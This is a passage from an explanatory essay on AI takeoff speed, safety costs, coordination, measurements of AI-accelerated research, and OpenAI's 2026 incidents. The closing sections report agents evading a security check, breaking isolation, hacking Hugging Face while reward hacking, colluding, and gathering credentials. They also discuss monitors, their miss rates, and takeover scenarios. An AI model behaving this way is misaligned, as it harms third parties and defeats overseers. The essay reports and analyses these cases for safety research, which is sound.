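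Christiano thinks there is a good chance that society could handle a 10% efficiency gap between safe and unsafe AI, but probably not a tenfold one. Researchers generally prefer to work on projects that help people, which puts unsafe projects at a slight disadvantage, and he expects informal pressure of this kind to cover small gaps. For a modest gap, regulation in the places with the most efficient industries might be enough. He would be surprised if countries managed to keep out unsafe AI that was many times more efficient, given their record on nuclear disarmament. The arithmetic supports his view that large gaps are much harder to handle, but it can't establish how large a gap society could manage.

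He concludes that researchers should aim for a good technical solution but don't need a perfect one. If society had a 5% chance of coping when safe systems were 1% efficient, a 10% chance at 10% efficiency and an 80% chance at 90%, then raising efficiency from 1% to 10% would improve the chance of coping by only 5 percentage points. Raising it from 10% to 90% would improve it by 70. These chances are invented, but they follow the order of his judgments.

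A developer may not have to pay the "safety tax", the extra cost of making AI safe, on every task. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, a forum post, proposes using very expensive, carefully vetted AI agents only for the few tasks where a mistake could be catastrophic. If 0.1% of actions cost 100 times as much and the rest cost the same as before, the total cost rises by about 10%, which in Christiano's terms makes the whole system about 91% efficient. If 5% of actions need the expensive agents, the total rises to almost six times the original and efficiency falls to 17%. The proposal therefore depends on knowing which tasks are dangerous. A bank can guess that its payment system is a high-risk area, but an AI with hidden aims might do its damage through a task that everyone had labeled routine.

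### Losing share without losing money

In the table's last row, the owners of safe systems still get 10% richer every year, even though their share falls sharply. Christiano makes the same point about absolute and relative wealth in a reply quoted in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*. He compares the situation to the rise of China, which he says makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. Similarly, people would be worse off only if they later had to fight the enriched AI systems or compete with them for scarce resources. With 20% of the world's resources, they would be poorly placed to do either.

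Keeping the efficiency gap small protects people's share only if safe systems can compete in every way that matters. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) examines the assumption that whatever strategy an unaligned AI uses to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people can use an analogous one. The researcher Wei Dai objected that an AI that defers to its users will go along with their mistakes, which unaligned AIs could exploit. For example, if a user is slow to see why a piece of land will matter in twenty years, an obedient assistant may let a rival buy it.

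Christiano replied that he had in mind an AI with broader instructions, such as to gain influence that the user can direct later and to keep the user in control. Dai answered that Christiano's earlier descriptions of safe AI involved much narrower instructions, like scheduling an appointment. Dai's worry seems like the right basis for measuring efficiency, because a system that does each task efficiently may still be outcompeted if it can only act on plans that its user understands.

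### When speed lowers the bar

Yudkowsky's argument suggests that a faster takeoff requires a better design. The postscript to Christiano's essay points partly the other way. If AI went from "who cares" to radically superhuman in days or weeks, while the rest of the world continued at its usual pace, the first developers might take over before anyone caught up. They could then use a safe system that was ten times less efficient, taking ten weeks to do what a reckless project would do in one. Christiano calls this an easy social solution because one project's lead would replace a worldwide agreement, but it fails if rivals are close behind.

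How far behind they need to be is easy to work out in a simple race. Let T be the time that the most efficient system needs to win, and L the leader's head start over a rival who will use such a system. A safe system with efficiency e needs time T/e, so it wins if T/e is less than T + L, or equivalently if

e > T / (T + L)

With a lead of six months, a takeoff of one week requires an efficiency of just under 4%, a takeoff of one year requires 67%, and one of two years requires 80%. The same lead therefore lowers the required efficiency far more when the takeoff is short. But if the lead is only a week, a one-week takeoff requires 50%.

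If AI improves very fast, a safe project can be less efficient, but it still has to be just as safe. A project that has time to be slow can spend nine of its ten weeks checking what its AI proposes, but it still has only those nine weeks to discover that it has misunderstood the AI. Yudkowsky could accept the whole postscript and still expect the project to fail, because his main worry is that nobody knows how to build a safe system, even an inefficient one.

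Christiano thinks such a fast takeoff is unlikely, and he doubts that an early project could or should take over the world. He says people who expect such a takeoff should care more about raising the efficiency of safe systems from 0.001% to 10%, since 10% may be all they need. He suspects they are also working on somewhat different safety problems and are more pessimistic overall.

A more modest version of the plan uses the lead as time for safety work. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes a 2026 plan for a responsible company whose rivals would overtake it within one to twelve months. By default, the company would pause once its AI was capable enough to take over safety research, and use most of its lead to make that AI trustworthy. It would save the rest because the AI would also need time to work safely. Even so, according to the summary, the most likely result is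 arguably still a takeover by misaligned AI.

Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls this "burning a lead" and points out that it provides only as much time as the lead contains. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates that a leading company acting alone might have two to nine months for safety work, while the US government might secure one to three years and strong international cooperation might allow ten. Greenblatt's estimates of the risk of an AI takeover range from 7% with strong international cooperation to 75% if developers make almost no effort. These are one researcher's guesses, but they imply that the danger from the same technical problem could depend heavily on how much time people agree to spend on it.

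### Making one safe AI protect everyone

In *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) approach the same question through coordination. They ask how local solutions, such as aligning one AI or cutting it off from the internet, could become global, covering every AI on Earth. They sort global solutions into four groups, mainly by how many AI systems eventually exist.

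| Group | How it would keep every AI safe | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Countries ban advanced AI or otherwise prevent it | Enforcement would take something like a world government, and people would lose AI's benefits |
| One AI | The first superintelligent AI stops anyone from building another | Rivals may see it as a weapon and attack first |
| Many AIs | AI systems watch each other and act together against any that turns rogue | The balance may collapse into war or rule by one system |
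| Humans inside AI | People join with AI, perhaps through brain implants or computer copies of brains | A stronger AI with no need for people may emerge within the system |

In the "one AI" group, a local solution becomes global because the first system is strong enough to impose it. The project's design then protects everyone, but any flaw in it also affects everyone.

Even a flawless design would create a political problem. If a company in the United States builds the first such AI, the AI has to prevent another from appearing in China. Turchin and colleagues note that this could count as an act of war under international law. A government that expected this might launch a nuclear strike to stop the project, so even announcing the plan could be dangerous. If other AI systems were nearly finished, they might resist being shut down, and people could die in the resulting war.

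The plan also lacks legitimacy. If the AI disabled a foreign laboratory's computers and reported that the laboratory was about to create something lethal, nobody outside the project could tell whether that was true or whether the owners had removed a competitor. The same power would let the project's leaders seize control of their own country. An international body could own the AI instead. The researcher Ben Goertzel has proposed an "AI Nanny", slightly more intelligent than people and with access to worldwide surveillance, to keep the planet under control while researchers work on the harder problems. But Turchin and colleagues think this may require a world government, which they consider unlikely to form peacefully under current conditions. Critics they cite add that making the Nanny safe would require solving almost all the problems it was supposed to give researchers time to solve.

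Voluntary agreements can concentrate power too. Carlsmith worries that an international regime for slowing AI development would tend to centralize it, especially if the regime let approved safety research continue. Somebody would have to decide which projects were safe enough to proceed, and those projects might become the only ones with advanced AI.

Turchin and colleagues prefer local solutions that could spread without conquest. A company could sell safe, limited AI so cheaply that few customers would bother to build their own, or sell safety tools as a service, much as antivirus companies do. This is a commercial version of Christiano's argument that a cheap enough safe design needs little enforcement. But a buyer could use the tools to align an AI with a selfish goal, as Turchin and colleagues acknowledge. And if safety stays expensive, competitors who are racing hard are likely to reject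 a safety solution even when the leader gives it to them, according to the 2026 roadmap.

### When the cost of safety peaks

Christiano's model uses a single efficiency gap, but the gap may change as AI becomes more capable. In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) measures the safety tax as the ratio of investment in safety to investment in capability, and asks how high it must be at each level of capability. Some problems have a lasting solution. Once engineers had error-correcting codes, they could send messages reliably over noisy lines by adding a small amount of extra data. Other problems keep returning, as in computer security, where each new kind of software gives attackers something new to exploit.

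A dangerous technology will often need the most safety work in the middle of its development. Early on, it is too weak to do much harm. Once it is mature, researchers already know how to make it safe and only have to apply what they know. In between, they have to do the research as well. Cotton-Barratt thinks that for AI this need will probably peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. Systems at about human level would struggle to build an independent base of power. By the time AI is vastly superhuman, people and earlier AI systems may have had a lot of practice at alignment, assuming people survive that practice.

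The height of the peak matters most for coordination. Developers could easily agree to spend an extra 0.1% on safety, but spending a thousand times as much on safety as on capability would require an extraordinary agreement. Peaks are also harder to deal with when they are sudden or long.

A jump in capability could leave even a careful project short of the safety work it needs. Suppose a project has done 100 units of work on capability and 10 on safety, which is enough for its current system. A breakthrough then makes its AI as capable as another 100 units of ordinary work would have, and at that level the required tax is 20%. The project now needs 40 units of safety work, 30 more than it has done. If it can do 10 units of work a month, it must work only on safety for three months, while a reckless rival with the same breakthrough continues to work on capability. If capability had risen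 gradually, the project could have spread those 30 units over the whole period.

A fast takeoff therefore makes a lead more valuable but the peak more abrupt. In this example, a project six months ahead could stop for three months, but a project one month ahead could not. Even the project with the longer lead has to recognize the peak when it arrives. Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, treats this ability to judge risk as a separate requirement, alongside making AI safer and being able to hold back. He compares AI development to exploring a cave full of toxic slime. The explorers need a lamp that melts the slime, the patience to wait while it melts, and a flashlight to see where it is.

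### What a single number hides

Under Christiano's definition, a system that reliably diverts 5% of its output is 95% safe, and so is a system that has a 5% chance of taking everything and otherwise diverts nothing, because the user can expect to capture 95% from either. If ten companies each run a system of the first kind, people keep 95% of the output and can study where the rest goes. If they each run one of the second kind, and the chances are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one system takes everything. Christiano acknowledges that many forecasters expect safety to be close to either 0 or 1, and he treats the fraction as an expected value to allow for this, but an expected value is a poor guide when people cannot recover from the bad outcome.

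The compounding example also leaves out violence and sabotage, since it lets unsafe systems gain influence only by growing faster. A group with only 1.6% of the world's resources after fifty years could still release an engineered virus or disable a power grid. Turchin and colleagues raise a similar worry about relying on many AIs to restrain each other, because one rogue system might kill everyone quickly through a local action. Christiano warns readers against getting too attached to conclusions that depend heavily on his model, and one of these is that a group with so few resources is harmless. A small efficiency gap makes a gradual economic takeover unlikely, but it gives much less protection against an attack.

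Better design could also change how willing people are to coordinate. Carlsmith describes two countries that could each rush to build superintelligence. If one country gets there first, the risk of extinction is 50% by its own reckoning, and if both go slowly, the risk is 10%. Let the first country value a future that it leads at 100 and a shared future at 75. Rushing while the other goes slowly is then worth 50 to it, and going slowly together is worth 67.5, so it has good reason to cooperate as long as the other does. (If the other rushes, it may do better to rush as well, which is why Carlsmith stresses that each side should show it is willing to hold back.)

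If researchers make rushed systems safer, so that the risk from rushing falls to 30% while the risk from going slowly stays at 10%, rushing is worth 70 and the country abandons the agreement. The technical improvement has then raised the risk of extinction from 10% to at least 30%. If the same research also cut the risk from going slowly to 5%, cooperation would be worth 71.25 and would survive. The payoffs are invented, but they show that design and coordination don't always make up for each other, because a safety technique can weaken an agreement if it helps people who rush much more than people who wait.

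AI might also make coordination easier. The 2026 roadmap suggests using AI to monitor agreements between rival countries. An AI inspector could examine a data center's secret work and report only whether the owners were keeping the agreement. Inspections would reveal much less to a rival, although both countries would have to trust the inspector. They would also need to have it working before the safety tax reached its peak. The time available for this depends on how quickly AI improves.

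## How fast AI is improving itself

The time people have to set up inspections or other measures depends partly on how much AI speeds up its own development. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published estimates from inside one leading laboratory. Within days, several forecasters said they now expected superhuman AI sooner.

### When improvement speeds itself up

Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth's 2025 work on a "software intelligence explosion" asks whether AI progress would speed up if AI did the research. To isolate the effect of better software, suppose that AI does all the research and the supply of computer chips stays the same. Let R be all the research effort that has ever gone into AI software, and let S be the quality of that software. If every doubling of R produces r doublings of S, then

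S = R^r

Better software does proportionally more research each month, so R grows at a rate proportional to S. In suitable units, the growth rate of S is

(1/S) dS/dt = r S^(1 − 1/r)

If r is above 1, this rate rises as S rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is 1, doublings come at regular intervals, and if r is below 1, each takes longer than the last. R is a running total, so a laboratory that doubles its staff adds to R twice as fast but does not double it.

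The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8 months | 7 years | 27 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 2 months | 3 years |
| 2 | 4 months | 8 days | 20 months |

Progress can accelerate without being very fast. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better, and at r = 1.2 they still take three years. At r = 2, the last five take only three months. In reality, r would probably fall as researchers used up the best ideas, so the acceleration would not last forever.

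The loop can also fail at several points. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides it into three links: better AI supplies more research labor, more labor adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Suppose one doubling of AI quality gives two doublings of labor, one doubling of labor gives half a doubling of effort because researchers share the same chips for experiments, and one doubling of accumulated effort gives 1.2 doublings of quality. The product is 2 × 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.2, which is above 1, so progress accelerates. If scarce chips cut the middle figure to 0.4, the product is 0.96 and progress slows. A small error in the estimate for one link can therefore change whether progress appears to accelerate or slow, and nobody has measured any of the links precisely.

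### How long a task AI can do

METR's best-known measure of progress is the time horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from how long the professionals took. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

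GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an AI can work alone for two hours, or that it can do half of everything a person does in two hours.

The longest time horizon of any AI model doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) now puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Horizons grow about 3.3-fold a year at the older rate and tenfold at the newer one. The best public model had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

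METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis could not rule out that METR gave harder tasks to better professionals. That would make the human times for those tasks too short relative to the easier ones, and the doubling time would also be wrong.

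The same proportional increase in task length may also reflect different gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty barely rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily after that. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models had already passed 30 minutes by March 2025, which makes the recent trend more impressive.

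The larger weakness is that METR's original tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and companies can train AI on such tasks by trial and error. The research group Epoch AI looked for faster progress on several measures and found it mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can also check the answers. Choosing which research question to pursue is much harder to score.

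METR has begun to test this kind of judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. So a model may be able to do several days' programming but still be unable to decide which programs are worth writing.

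### Inside one laboratory

Measurements of AI research itself come mostly from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work. The estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models, and those ratings may be wrong about who led a project.

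Even if the 26% share is right, it doesn't measure how much Claude speeds up research. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% no faster than before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if Claude leads mostly unimportant work.

Counts of code are similarly hard to interpret. By mid-2026 Anthropic's code output had risen eightfold, and a July analysis by METR (2026) offers two possible explanations. AI may have made writing code at least 23 times as fast, but the extra code added little because something else was limiting research. Or the gain in coding speed may have been smaller and the extra code very useful. The analysis uses a model by Thomas Kwa that others at METR disagree with.

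METR tried to measure the pace of progress more directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing test scores for released and unreleased models and data on training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

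The size of the acceleration is very uncertain. Lorica notes that estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analyzed the scores, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when models from other laboratories are included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes two possible readings. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are.

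Public models give weaker evidence that AI progress is accelerating than unreleased ones do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump and otherwise no change in pace. That reading is hard to sustain once the unreleased models are included, but outsiders can't test them.

Readers can't check most of the other evidence either. METR says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk. It agreed in a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning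 threshold. An evaluator with access to internal data is a much better source than a company's own announcement, but readers still have to trust METR's judgment on the most important question, how much of the acceleration AI caused.

### Ten times the labor for twice the progress

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra starts from the fact that models improve through both better algorithms and more computing power for training.

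Suppose computing power and algorithms each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. To reach four units while computing power still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, which means improving three times as fast. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If labor and chips matter equally, research output grows with the square root of labor, so tripling output takes nine times as much labor. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and Cotra's rough estimate is ten times as much labor.

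This result depends on a long chain of assumptions and is sensitive to the first number. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the same arithmetic gives 1.8 times for algorithms and about 3.2 times for labor, before adjusting for new ideas becoming harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to ten. This is weak support, because a May review by METR (2026) found that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff gave little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions.

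The calculation also shows how much of the extra labor is wasted. If ten times the labor only doubles the pace of progress, shortages of chips and easy ideas are already holding research back. AI researchers may be getting their work done much faster while the pace of model improvement rises much less.

### Research that AI still does badly

Tests of whether AI can do research by itself have given much weaker results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the human method. They achieved 15% and 2% of its gain, respectively, and their write-ups overstated what they had found. Two newer models did better, but they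 had already learned of the method and still did not fully solve the task.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two questions from research that people had done but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results.

More recent models have similar trouble with ordinary research work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks they tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

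These results are compatible with a doubled pace at Anthropic. Epoch AI tested whether an AI could find one substantial new idea alone, while METR measured what people and AI achieved together. If progress comes mostly from thousands of small improvements, as Hanson argued, AI can greatly speed it up by writing code and running experiments while people choose the direction. But one training method and two research questions are a very small sample, and models have improved since.

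The failures matter more for future progress, because recursive self-improvement would require a model that can do nearly all AI research by itself, and no model has shown that it can. As long as people have to choose the questions and catch the bad results, their working hours limit how fast AI can improve itself.

### What could hold the loop back

Chips are the most obvious limit. If researchers have ten times as many ideas but no more chips to test them on, most ideas have to wait. Davidson thinks the doubled pace rules out the strongest version of this argument, in which extra labor hardly helps unless computing power grows faster too. The doubled pace doesn't rule out a chip shortage later. Some algorithms may also work only in very large models, so researchers might not discover them until they can train larger models.

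Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz points out, so outsiders can't tell which ones METR considered or how closely it examined them.

Experiments also take time. Suppose a research project takes 20 days of thinking and programming and then 10 days of waiting for a model to train. If AI makes the first part ten times as fast, the project takes 12 days instead of 30, and even if AI makes that part instant, the project still takes 10 days. The team can work at most three times as fast until it finds a way to shorten the training run or do without it.

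Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, turns this into a more general argument. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models a researcher who has to choose which of many ideas to test. A fraction p of the ideas would work. With probability β, which stands for intelligence, the researcher picks the best one, and otherwise they pick at random. The chance that the next test succeeds is

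β + (1 − β)p

A brilliant researcher might have β = 0.9 and an ordinary one β = 0.1. If half of all ideas would work, their chances of success are 95% and 55%, so the brilliant researcher makes progress only 1.7 times as fast. If one idea in a hundred would work, their chances are about 90% and 11%, and the brilliant researcher is 8.3 times as fast. This ratio never exceeds 0.9/0.1, or nine, however rare good ideas become.

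Intelligence therefore helps most where most ideas fail. But someone still has to test those ideas, and in Luuk's model intelligence does not make the tests any faster. In a simulation, even a perfect chooser needed about 900 units of time to finish when each test took 100 units, and about nine when each test took one. An AI could be far faster than any human scientist and still take years to develop a drug if each trial takes months.

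The ceiling of nine is less informative than it looks, because it follows from the choice of 0.1 for the ordinary researcher. If people spot the best idea only one time in a thousand, the same formula allows a 900-fold advantage. In the model, researchers also test one idea at a time. A laboratory could test a thousand at once, or try them on small, cheap AI models before starting a long training run. That would shorten the search even if no single test became faster. The argument about waiting is stronger than the formula, because a cell culture doesn't grow faster under a cleverer scientist.

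Luuk accepts that trial and error is much faster in purely digital work. This includes most AI research, which consists largely of writing code and training models. Some training runs last weeks, but many experiments finish within hours, so Luuk's argument does little to rule out a fast takeoff in software. It is a better objection to the next step in Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario, in which an AI that has worked out how proteins fold has working molecular machines about a week later. Even there, it doesn't apply to an AI that needs no new discovery because a dangerous weapon or an insecure network already exists.

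People can also create delays on purpose. When Luuk added slow outside approvals to the digital simulation, the brilliant researcher's advantage fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. A fast system lost a larger share of its potential speed to the approvals because it wasted so little time elsewhere.

### What forecasters now expect

In the AI Futures Project's scenario "AI 2027", AI fully automates coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. For a while, its authors thought that events were running behind the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to roughly 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had shortened only slightly.

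Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their minds in November because of METR's estimate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculate that it implies a speed-up from AI of about 1.7 times, which would put the real world five months ahead of "AI 2027". They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best researchers and no AI. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

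This evidence surprised many people, so forecasters had good reason to change their forecasts. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. But a large part of the new forecast depends on one estimate from one company, and the plausible range for that estimate includes figures not far above Greenblatt's.

Davidson read the same assessment and drew a more cautious conclusion. He now thinks AI will automate AI research much sooner than he used to expect. He changed his view of what happens afterward only moderately, because the first link in the loop looks much stronger but the supply of chips could still weaken the second. He thinks the loop may or may not accelerate.

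The RAND study gives reasons to distrust anyone's precise dates. Few forecasts about advanced AI can be checked yet, so nobody knows which forecasters are reliable, and people in the same organization often look at the same data and disagree. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching for events that would make slower forecasts hard to defend. One is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research; Anthropic's estimate for its own research is 26%. Another is AI completing software projects that last several weeks on its own. If METR's trend continued from 27 hours, an AI would have an even chance of completing an 80-hour task in less than six months, though real projects are messier than METR's tasks.

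### Which kind of fast takeoff the evidence supports

None of these measurements supports a takeoff of minutes to days, which is what Bostrom meant by "fast". Doubling times are still several months, and research still depends on chips, training runs and human judgment. For a takeoff that fast, the feedback loop would have to become much stronger once AI could improve itself without people. This could happen, but no one has observed a system that can do so.

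The evidence fits better with a takeoff lasting several months to several years, which Bostrom called moderate. The AI Futures Project's earlier estimate of 1.5 years falls in this range, as do the cases in the table where r is between 1.2 and 2. A much slower takeoff is also possible if AI keeps failing at the kind of judgment that Epoch AI and METR tested.

Christiano's definition needs figures for the whole economy, which laboratory test scores can't provide. An essay on Cotra's blog Planned Obsolescence proposes counting how many years' worth of progress in batteries, materials, robots and other physical technology happen in one calendar year. On the fast view it describes, AI becomes vastly superhuman within months while physical technology hardly changes, and then centuries' worth of inventions arrive in months or less. On the slow view, the cycle of AI improving itself needs robots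 and chip factories as well as software, so people see physical changes earlier, but the whole process still takes only a few years. Present measurements cover the software but provide almost no information about the factories.

For safety, whether a takeoff leaves society time to respond matters more than whether r is above 1. Progress could be too fast for society even if r is not above 1. Davidson expects that automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast, even if it never accelerated after that, and he thinks society could not handle this. At three times the old pace, if a government took two years to act, AI would advance in that time as much as it previously would have in six.

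## Whether lessons from weaker systems carry over

If AI improves too fast for governments to follow, safety depends heavily on what developers learn from each system before they build the next. Yudkowsky and Christiano both think developers can learn something from systems too weak to be dangerous, but they disagree about how much. In 2026 OpenAI stopped some of its work three times over safety concerns, and its findings are relevant to this disagreement.

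### What would count as an answer

Testing directly whether the failures of AI systems that people can correct predict the failures of systems they can't would require building a system that nobody can correct. Researchers can instead compare successive correctable models and check how well the failures of one predicted the failures of the next.

Suppose a developer finds and repairs ten kinds of serious failure in one model, then finds four new kinds in its successor and one in the model after that. Those results would support iterative deployment, especially if the repairs also prevented failures they weren't designed to prevent. If the developer found ten new kinds each time, and they became harder to notice and more damaging with each model, the results would support Yudkowsky's view.

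The chance that the next failure is of a new kind roughly equals the share of past failures whose kind has appeared only once. I. J. Good, who described the intelligence explosion, published this rule in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If a developer has recorded 200 failures and 10 of them are the only ones of their kind, the chance is about 5%. But the rule assumes that the process producing the failures hasn't changed, so it might work for another week with the same model and could be badly wrong for a stronger one.

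### A model that worked for days

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes the company's attempt that year to learn from one of its own models. The model could work alone for very long periods and had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. When OpenAI allowed limited, monitored use inside the company, the model misbehaved in ways that the existing tests had missed.

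Earlier models usually gave up when they ran into a security restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, OpenAI had told it to report its results only inside the company, while the task's public rules called for a public post. The model followed the public rules and got around a restriction to do so. In another case, it looked for other systems' private answers and kept going after a security check stopped it. It wrote explicitly in its reasoning that it was avoiding the check. Each of its steps could look acceptable by itself, so a safeguard that approved actions one at a time might have let the whole plan through.

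OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, added a monitor that watches a whole session and can halt it, and let users see more clearly what the model was doing. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. After OpenAI trained the model to remember them, the model stayed aligned for longer. This may be the most encouraging part of the account, because better memory should help with problems nobody has seen yet.

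Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It reported no serious evasion in the several weeks after access resumed.

The replay is weaker evidence than a test on unfamiliar problems would be, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards with these failures in mind and a rerun does not always produce the same misbehavior. Even a monitor that caught all of 20 serious actions could have a true miss rate as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level, because 20 is a small sample. The "low severity" label also partly reflected luck. In one missed case, the model tried to shut down every program it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out before it ran.

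### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI published that account on July 20, the same day its investigators established that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reported that the same unreleased model was behind both episodes, though other accounts differ. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the breach mainly to an internal research model, which the company was testing for cybersecurity skills under reduced safeguards. METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research also investigated and published their own report.

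OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart and offline, but the agents found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. From about July 10, they broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for answers to the test. Many already had the right answer by then, but carried on because they mistakenly believed the test also checked how they had found it.

In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not know how much this mattered. They repaired the affected system and restarted the tests, and by July 8 the agents had found new ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. In this case the earlier failures did predict the later one, but the company did not act on them in time.

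OpenAI's monitors were not running on these tests. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, because by then OpenAI had used what it knew about the incident to improve its monitoring.

Training had contributed to the behavior. This kind of cheating is called reward hacking: getting a high score without doing the task as intended. It became more common during one training run, and the training then reinforced it. OpenAI also thinks that agents learned to cooperate on tasks where it allowed them to, and then cooperated on tasks where it had not. This is harder to guard against than the cheating, because the agents developed a harmful habit from learning something harmless.

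The agents were also stuck. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw something similar when it accidentally set a model an impossible task. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the model tried to get into the institute's testing systems from outside and set off a security alert. Given this pattern, a developer could test what each new model does when a task can't be done.

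Some agents at OpenAI stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. Other agents saw what the group was doing and refused to join in. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann had expected behavior like the group's in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), which argued that systems trained like the best models of the time could learn to deceive for reward, form goals that carry over beyond their training, and seek power to achieve them.

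OpenAI found that its normal product safeguards can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test. But if the model attacked in 10% of runs without the safeguards, a 100-fold reduction would still leave attacks in 0.1% of runs, or ten in every 10,000.

OpenAI calls the breach a "warning shot" and says future incidents may not resemble it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which their models reached real organizations during tests.

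### The pauses of August and September

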